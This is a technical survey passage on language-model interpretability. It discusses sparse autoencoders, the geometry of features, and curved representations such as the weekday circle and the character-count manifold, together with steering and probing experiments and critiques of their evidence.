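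Each word's vector was the average of its states from four short prompts, such as a request to define the word. Each of the 32 scales had an axis built from ten pairs of opposites, by subtracting one word's vector from the other's and averaging the differences. The subtraction removes any offset that all states share. The correlation between words' positions along an axis and their average human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8 across the scales. The correlations were about as high in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 70 billion.

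The angles between the axes also matched the survey. When people tended to rate the same words high on two scales, the axes for those scales had a high cosine similarity. The first three principal components accounted for more than 45% of the variance of the 32 axes in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. They would account for 9% if all the axes were perpendicular.

Finally, they steered the models by adding a vector along one axis, a third as long as the state, to the state at the word being rated. They then asked the model to choose between the two ends of a different scale. Pushing "piano" towards beautiful made the model more likely to call it soft, and such side effects were larger when the two axes had a higher cosine. Both the side effects and the intended effects of steering were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

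Random directions would show none of these correlations, so the objection to polytopes doesn't apply to this evidence. But it covers only broad, evaluative properties of single words. The strongest shared component is good versus bad, and people associate pleasant things with each other, both in their judgments and in their writing. This evidence doesn't show that the angles between more specific features, such as "in French" and "contains a date", mean anything.

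### Whether a list of features is enough

The steering results bear on a broader argument about superposition, which interpretability researchers have debated since at least 2024. The argument is that plain descriptions of what every latent means and when it is active would not fully explain the activation space, even if the sparse autoencoder were perfect. If they did, someone could rebuild an equivalent space from the descriptions by placing the features along any set of nearly perpendicular directions. But the rebuilt space would lack some of the original's structure. In real models, for example, the vectors for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and the pieces of a split latent stay near each other. Adding the decoder matrix would not complete the explanation, because nobody understands a table of millions of numbers.

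One reply is that superposition theory can add the correlations between features. This is mathematically enough, because the inner products of all pairs of vectors determine their arrangement up to a rotation or reflection. But a million features have 500 billion such pairs, so the arrangement still needs an explanation of its own. Another reply came from one of the researchers who had found the circles. Their search covered 500 groups of latents in GPT-2 and about 2,000 in Mistral 7B, and only the days of the week and the months stood out clearly. Such structure may be rare, or people looking at two-dimensional plots may recognise only the shapes they already know.

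Proponents of the argument also cite UMAP plots of decoder columns, in which related features form clusters. These plots are weaker evidence than the circle because UMAP itself can create or break up patterns. The spillovers that Kozlowski and Boutyline measured are better evidence because they show that the angle between two vectors affects what the model does.

Angles between representation vectors aren't always meaningful. Garg and colleagues construct a set in which all representation vectors point in nearly the same direction, yet every feature remains readable. They add one fixed vector to all representation vectors and a different one, almost perpendicular to the first, to all probe vectors. Interference comes from the overlap between one feature's probe and another's representation vector, which these additions hardly change. Claims about how features are arranged are therefore safer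 when they concern these overlaps or their effects, rather than only the cosines between decoder columns.

The argument refutes the idea that any nearly perpendicular placement would suffice, but it leaves open a richer form of superposition. Prieto and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, trained small networks on features that tend to occur together. Interference between such features can be useful. If "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, for example, some overlap between their vectors helps the network read both more accurately. When width was limited or large weights were penalized, these networks produced clusters and circles much like those in language models. How often features occur together may therefore explain part of the arrangement, though this has yet to be shown for a large model.

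### Features of the data or of the model

A sparse autoencoder is trained only on a model's states, which contain a great deal that the rest of the model may never use. This is a problem even if the autoencoder reconstructs the states perfectly. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve but processes each number separately. Anyone who studies its activations will find the curve and may wrongly conclude that the network uses it.

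The preference for short sums causes a related problem. A model might represent coloured shapes using perpendicular vectors of length 1 for red, blue, square and circle, with later layers that read colour and shape separately. If an autoencoder with four latents learns these four features, a red square activates two latents, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. If it instead learns "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", a red square activates only one latent, with the value $\sqrt 2$, and the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training favours the combinations, even though the model doesn't use them.

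The bias can also favor describing features separately. If ten features from one family and ten from another are present at once, describing them separately takes 20 latents, while describing every pair takes 100. The objection still holds, because which description is sparser depends on the data, and the model's computation need not use the sparser one.

Critics of the objection have made three main replies:

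- Researchers can test whether the model uses a direction by steering along it or removing it. That catches directions with no effect, but a direction merely close to the one the model uses will also pass.
- A list that contains "red square" is useful to people even if the model works with red and square separately, and one can trace the effects of each latent on later layers. Defenders of the objection answer that the same could be said of the model's raw coordinates, which also contain everything. The reply to this is that raw coordinates don't tell a reader which concepts are present, and latents may.
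- Newer methods use more of the network. Transcoders reproduce what a layer computes from its input, and end-to-end autoencoders learn to preserve the model's output. These methods help, but a pattern in the data that passes unused through several layers could still fool a transcoder.

The measurements partly support the objection. Dan Braun and colleagues found that at one site in a model, the direction with the highest variance had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 latents for it, while an end-to-end one used two. But latents can't be purely features of the data, since the model in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's rotation experiments responded differently to mixtures of latents than to mixtures of random directions.

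The largest reported gap between variance and effect comes from a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues describe. They computed a direction for each token in the vocabulary by averaging, over many texts, how a small change in the state would affect the chance of producing that token, now or later. They then split the vectors for various concepts into a sum of 16 of these directions and a remainder. The sum typically contained 6 to 7% of the variance. When they asked the model for a member of a category and replaced the sum with that of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder, which contained over 90% of the variance, had this effect in 5% of trials. The method relies on a linear approximation, and the experiment is hard for others to repeat because the models are proprietary.

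## Describing concepts by curves and surfaces

A direction can represent how strongly a feature is present, but some concepts have values with their own structure. Days of the week form a cycle, years follow an order, and places have positions on a map. In several language models, the states for such values lie along a curve or surface that spans a few dimensions of activation space. Each curve or surface represents a single concept, so it can exist whether or not all the states at a layer form one manifold.

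### The circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find the best-known example. They grouped decoder columns with high cosine similarity, rebuilt states from one group at a time, and plotted the results on their main axes of variation. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others did the same for the months and the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

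No single direction can hold a cycle without distorting it. If Monday to Sunday get the positions 0 to 6 along a line, then Sunday and Monday end up farthest apart although they are neighbours. The order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday keeps all neighbours within two places of each other, but it puts Tuesday next to Sunday. Two coordinates solve the problem. Day number $d$ goes to

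$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

and moving on by some number of days is a rotation, which a matrix can carry out.

The circle lies in a flat plane, and a model can add a point on it to other features like any vector. It is a counterexample only to the idea that every feature is a single direction. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A feature made of latitude and longitude might be reducible, because the two can vary independently. The circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values.

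To test whether models use the circle of weekdays, the researchers asked questions like "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31. The researchers then replaced the model's internal state at the day's name with an average state plus the point on the circle for a different day. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the whole state from a question about that different day.

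So later layers use the circle to determine the day, but they don't necessarily add days by rotating it. GPT-2 has the circle but gets only 8 of the 49 questions right. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama solves such problems with ordinary base-10 addition.

### Why a curve bends through more than two dimensions

Seven values fit comfortably on a circle. With 150, neighbours are hard to tell apart, and values some distance apart still look alike. A loop through six dimensions can go round at three speeds at once:

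$$\phi(t) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 3}\,(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \cos 3t,\ \sin 3t)$$

It is still a one-dimensional curve. The table gives the cosine similarity of two values when 150 values are evenly spaced around each loop.

| Steps apart | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.31 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Six-dimensional loop | 0.996 | 0.63 | −0.08 | −0.44 | 0.00 | −0.33 |

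On the second loop, neighbouring values are 2.2 times as far apart, even though the vectors have not grown longer. The similarity falls to zero by the 20th step. Ideally it would then stay there, so that only nearby values looked alike, but that takes many more dimensions. With only six, the similarity drops below zero and then rises again, a pattern engineers call ringing.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found the same pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also reproduced it without a language model by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others, and the points settled into a rippling loop.

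### How a model counts characters

The study looks at line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width, such as old emails and court rulings. To predict a break, the model has to count the characters in the current line, find the document's line width, and determine whether the next word fits. It receives only token numbers, which don't show how long a word is.

Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped prose to widths of 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 states for each character count. Six dimensions contained 95% of the variance of these 150 averages, which followed a twisting curve in order of count. A linear probe also predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model stores a quantity along a straight line. Replacing the average for one count with that for another within the six dimensions changed the model's prediction about whether to break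 the line. Deleting these dimensions seriously harmed the model's predictions only where a line break came next.

The comparison with the line width happens in attention. At each line break, the model holds a second curve, for the width of the line that has just ended. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and a width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. A few heads multiply the count by $W_Q$ and the width by $W_K$, which turns one curve onto the other with a small offset and raises the cosine to nearly 1. On a plain circle, the inner product for count $i$ and width $w$ would be

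$$\cos\bigl(a\,(i + \varepsilon - w)\bigr)$$

with a constant $a$ for the spacing. It is largest when the line is $\varepsilon$ characters short of full, so the head attends to the previous line break just as the current line runs out, whatever the width. If the model stored both quantities as single numbers, their inner product would be an ordinary product, which grows with both and has no peak where they match.

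One such attention head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17 because its output is similar in both cases. Several heads with different offsets together cover the range. In the model's late layers, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary computed from averages identified real line breaks with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

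This is the most thorough account so far of a curve that a model has been shown to compute with, but outsiders can't replicate the work because the model is proprietary. The count is also less precise than the curve suggests, since probes for it are typically off by about five characters.

### Where the curves come from

Alexander Modell, Patrick Rubin-Delanchy and Nick Whiteley proposed an explanation in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025). It connects the similarity of two vectors to the distance $s$ between the values they stand for. Suppose all the vectors have length 1 and their cosine is $g(s^2)$, a function that starts at 1 and falls smoothly. Then for small $s$

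$$\lVert \phi(z) - \phi(z')\rVert^2 = 2\bigl(1 - g(s^2)\bigr) \approx 2\,\lvert g'(0)\rvert\, s^2$$

Short steps along the curve are therefore proportional to short steps in the concept, so the length of a longer path, which is the sum of its short steps, is also proportional to distance in the concept. Straight-line distance between points is not. For example, if $g(s^2) = e^{-s^2/2}$, the points for values 3 units apart and for values 10 units apart are both separated by about 1.41 in a straight line, but by 3 and 10 along the curve.

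To explain why similarity depends on distance, Dhruva Karkada and colleagues (2026) point to a symmetry in language statistics. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how many months lie between them. For a smaller example, suppose the association between two days of the week is 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.2 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. The table of these numbers has the same pattern around every day, and the eigenvectors of any such table are waves around the cycle.

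| Wave | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Constant | 2.60 |
| Once around the week | 1.66 (cosine and sine) |
| Twice around | 0.37 (cosine and sine) |
| Three times around | 0.17 (cosine and sine) |

A model that must compress the table into a few dimensions does best by keeping the waves with the largest eigenvalues. The constant wave has the same value for every day, and the next two waves give each day's coordinates on a circle.

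Prieto and colleagues explain circles differently, as a result of useful interference between features that tend to occur together. In both accounts, a circle can appear because of how people write about the calendar, even in a model that never computes with it.

### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared a curve fitted to a model's states with one fitted to its predictions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B all 49 questions of the form "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the state at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They reduced the states to 64 principal components, averaged the states that shared a correct answer, and drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve built from cubic pieces, through the seven averages.

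For the second curve, they averaged the next-token distributions in the same way, keeping a probability for each day and one for everything else. They measured distances between distributions $p$ and $q$ with the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\lVert \sqrt p - \sqrt q\,\rVert$$

which becomes an ordinary distance once every probability is replaced by its square root. The predictions also form a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to the days on either side of it.

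They did the same for months, letters and ages. Then they measured the distance along the curve of predictions between pairs of points and correlated it with two measures of the distance between the corresponding states.

| Concept | Averages | Correlation, along the curve of states | Correlation, straight line between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
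| Letters | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Next they moved the state from one average to another in 50 steps and let the model finish its calculation at each step. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens were sometimes more likely than any day. To score a path, they added up how far the model's predictions along it were from the curve of natural predictions.

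They also ran the experiment backwards. They picked a path along the curve of predictions and searched for states that would produce it. The search started from a straight line between the two averages. The last two columns below show how closely the path they found and the straight line each follow the curve of states.

| Concept | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line | $R^2$, path found | $R^2$, straight line |
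|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested an arrangement that existed only in the prompt. They assigned unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a sequence of 2,048 words from a random walk on the grid. Llama's average states formed a curved sheet. Steering along one of the sheet's coordinates changed the row of the predicted word and left the column almost unchanged. The statistics of the training text can't directly explain this arrangement, because the words had no grid positions in that text.

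### How much of the match is built in

The correlations of 0.999 are weaker evidence than they seem, because for letters and ages the researchers supplied the order before drawing the curves. If the 91 averages for the ages were random points in 64 dimensions, they would all be about equally far apart, so the length of the curve between two ages would be almost proportional to the difference in age. The lengths along two unrelated curves of this kind would have a correlation well above 0.99, while the straight-line distances would correlate with hardly anything.

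For weekdays and months, the order came from the states, which is better evidence. But the weekday figure of 0.99 is based on seven averages. Wurgaft and colleagues added four interpolated points for each pair of days to get more pairs of points, so most of the distances used to calculate the figure involve points from the spline.

The orderly transitions under steering also result partly from how the curve is constructed. It passes exactly through the average for each day, where the model can be expected to predict that day. A curve drawn through the days in alphabetical order would probably shift probability from day to day in that order too. Any advantage of calendar order can appear only between the averages, and comparing the results with those for shuffled orders would show how large it is.

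The comparison with straight lines is also slightly uneven. The curved path changed only the 64 components and kept the rest of the state produced by the prompt, whereas the straight path replaced the whole state with a mixture of averages. Some of the odd predictions may come from losing the rest of the original state. The backward search is harder to explain this way, because it started from the straight line and still moved towards the curve, though less convincingly for ages.

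All four concepts have values that people already list in order, and the model's answers name those values directly. Wurgaft and colleagues mention refusal and sycophancy as concepts still to be tested. Nobody knows whether sycophancy can be described by a curve, or what position along that curve would measure.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

A spline through the days of the week has a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, even if no text produces a state there. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that such points are meaningful. In Mistral 7B, putting "very early" before a day's name moved the state slightly towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next.

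In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They steered the layer 2 activation at the day's name around the ring, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. The response changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. It was smoother when they steered at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done. Steering at layer 2 on Wurgaft and colleagues' own questions produced steps again. A late state determines the logits fairly directly, so we can infer little about the earlier representation from a smooth response to steering near the output.

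Janiak and colleagues found the same flat stretches and sharp borders between the states of different prompts. Gupta and colleagues mapped those around the ring of days with the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28, which measures how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect layer 28. The Jacobian was smallest overall at the seven days, and the insensitive zones extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes.

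They then looked for texts that would fill the gaps:

- **Time of day.** In sentences like "It was 9 pm on Monday", 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. The hour moved a day by at most 6.3° around the ring, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as much. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long step off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours.
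- **Uncertainty.** With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the states stayed near the spoke of one day or the other. As the odds became more even, they moved towards the centre, not around the ring.
- **Ordinary text.** In 32,799 web excerpts ending in a weekday, states for the same day were widely scattered, by 0.65 times the radius of the ring. Gupta and colleagues swapped in the other six days and subtracted the average of all seven versions of each excerpt. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters remained. The context had mostly shifted the whole ring without turning it.

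The last two results are stronger evidence than the staircase, which comes partly from the logits of the weekday names. A weaker pattern remained when the researchers excluded those logits. It is also unclear whether low sensitivity reliably marks where real states lie. Still, the weekday ring seems to be an arrangement of seven separate states. The same may not be true of other curves. There are only seven days, whereas the averages along the counting curve come from 150 different counts, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

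### Looking for curves without knowing the concept

In most of these studies, researchers chose a concept, grouped the states by the concept's value and drew a curve through the group averages. This method can only find curves for concepts that researchers think to test.

Sparse autoencoders are one way to find a curve, because each latent covers part of it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten latents covered the character count, with one responding to counts of about 35 to 55 and the next to 45 to 65. Mixing neighbouring decoder columns in changing proportions reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues say they made little progress with probes until they had seen these latents, because they had been probing for the wrong quantities. But they picked the ten out of ten million by checking which latents varied with the count, so by then they needed to know what they were looking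 for.

Engels and colleagues search without that knowledge. They score each group of latents by how poorly its states split into simpler parts, and the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups in GPT-2. They couldn't interpret most of the other high-scoring groups, and the score uses only two dimensions at a time, so it could miss a curve that needs six.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, replace the single list of directions with many local ones. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, divides activation space into regions and describes a state in region $k$ as

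$$h \approx \mu_k + W_k z$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions that apply only there, and $z$ says how far the state lies along each. They fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million states from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions collected a single word in different contexts, others a theme such as film genres. A curved set of states would appear as a chain of neighbouring regions, each of them flat.

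They tested the method by locating the part of a state that stores a given fact, such as the continent a city is in, and swapping it for another. The regions did better than sparse autoencoders on all eight tasks. On the two multiple-choice tasks, they scored 80% and 71% in the two models, well below the 92% that the best method trained with labels scored in both. In Llama they also did worse than plain PCA. By median score, moving a state towards the centre of a region steered Gemma about twice as well as using a sparse autoencoder's latents. In Llama the advantage was smaller and disappeared at layer 8, and writing the topic into the prompt beat both methods.

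Shafran and colleagues join neighbouring regions into themes such as emotions, but the fitted model doesn't specify which regions belong together or in what order, so the method can't discover curves on its own. In a sample of 670 regions, a language model judged that 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours and 20% with all three. Following a chain of neighbouring regions would therefore often lead to a different theme.

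Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, starts from a known concept but lets the data determine the shape. An ordinary linear probe predicts a fixed quantity, such as a year $z$. Modell's probe searches for whichever functions $f$ of the year a linear map can predict best from the states $h_i$, by minimising

$$\sum_i \bigl(f(z_i) - \langle w, h_i\rangle - b\bigr)^2$$

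plus penalties on large weights and on sharp bends in $f$. Each function has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the ones before it. A second regression finds the vector $u_k$ along which the states vary with $f_k$, and the curve is

$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots$$

In Llama 2 7B's representations of 29,503 songs, films and books, the first function was close to the year. Combinations of the first five functions only roughly identified individual decades, with an $R^2$ of 0.34 to 0.44 on new titles. For places in the United States, the same method gave a surface on which many states were approximately separable.

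Modell then added points from the time curve to the state at the end of a title and asked the model for the release date. This made dates near the target year more likely. The effect was largest at layers 8 and 14, and there was none from layer 20 onwards. The results depended heavily on the target year, and aiming for the 1950s often stopped the model from giving a year.

The probe needs labelled examples, perhaps tens of thousands of them for the largest models. The penalty on bends favours smooth curves from the start. Modell also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text, which is doubtful for release dates. Disco records cluster in the 1970s and streaming series in the 2010s, so part of the curve for time may reflect changes in genre.
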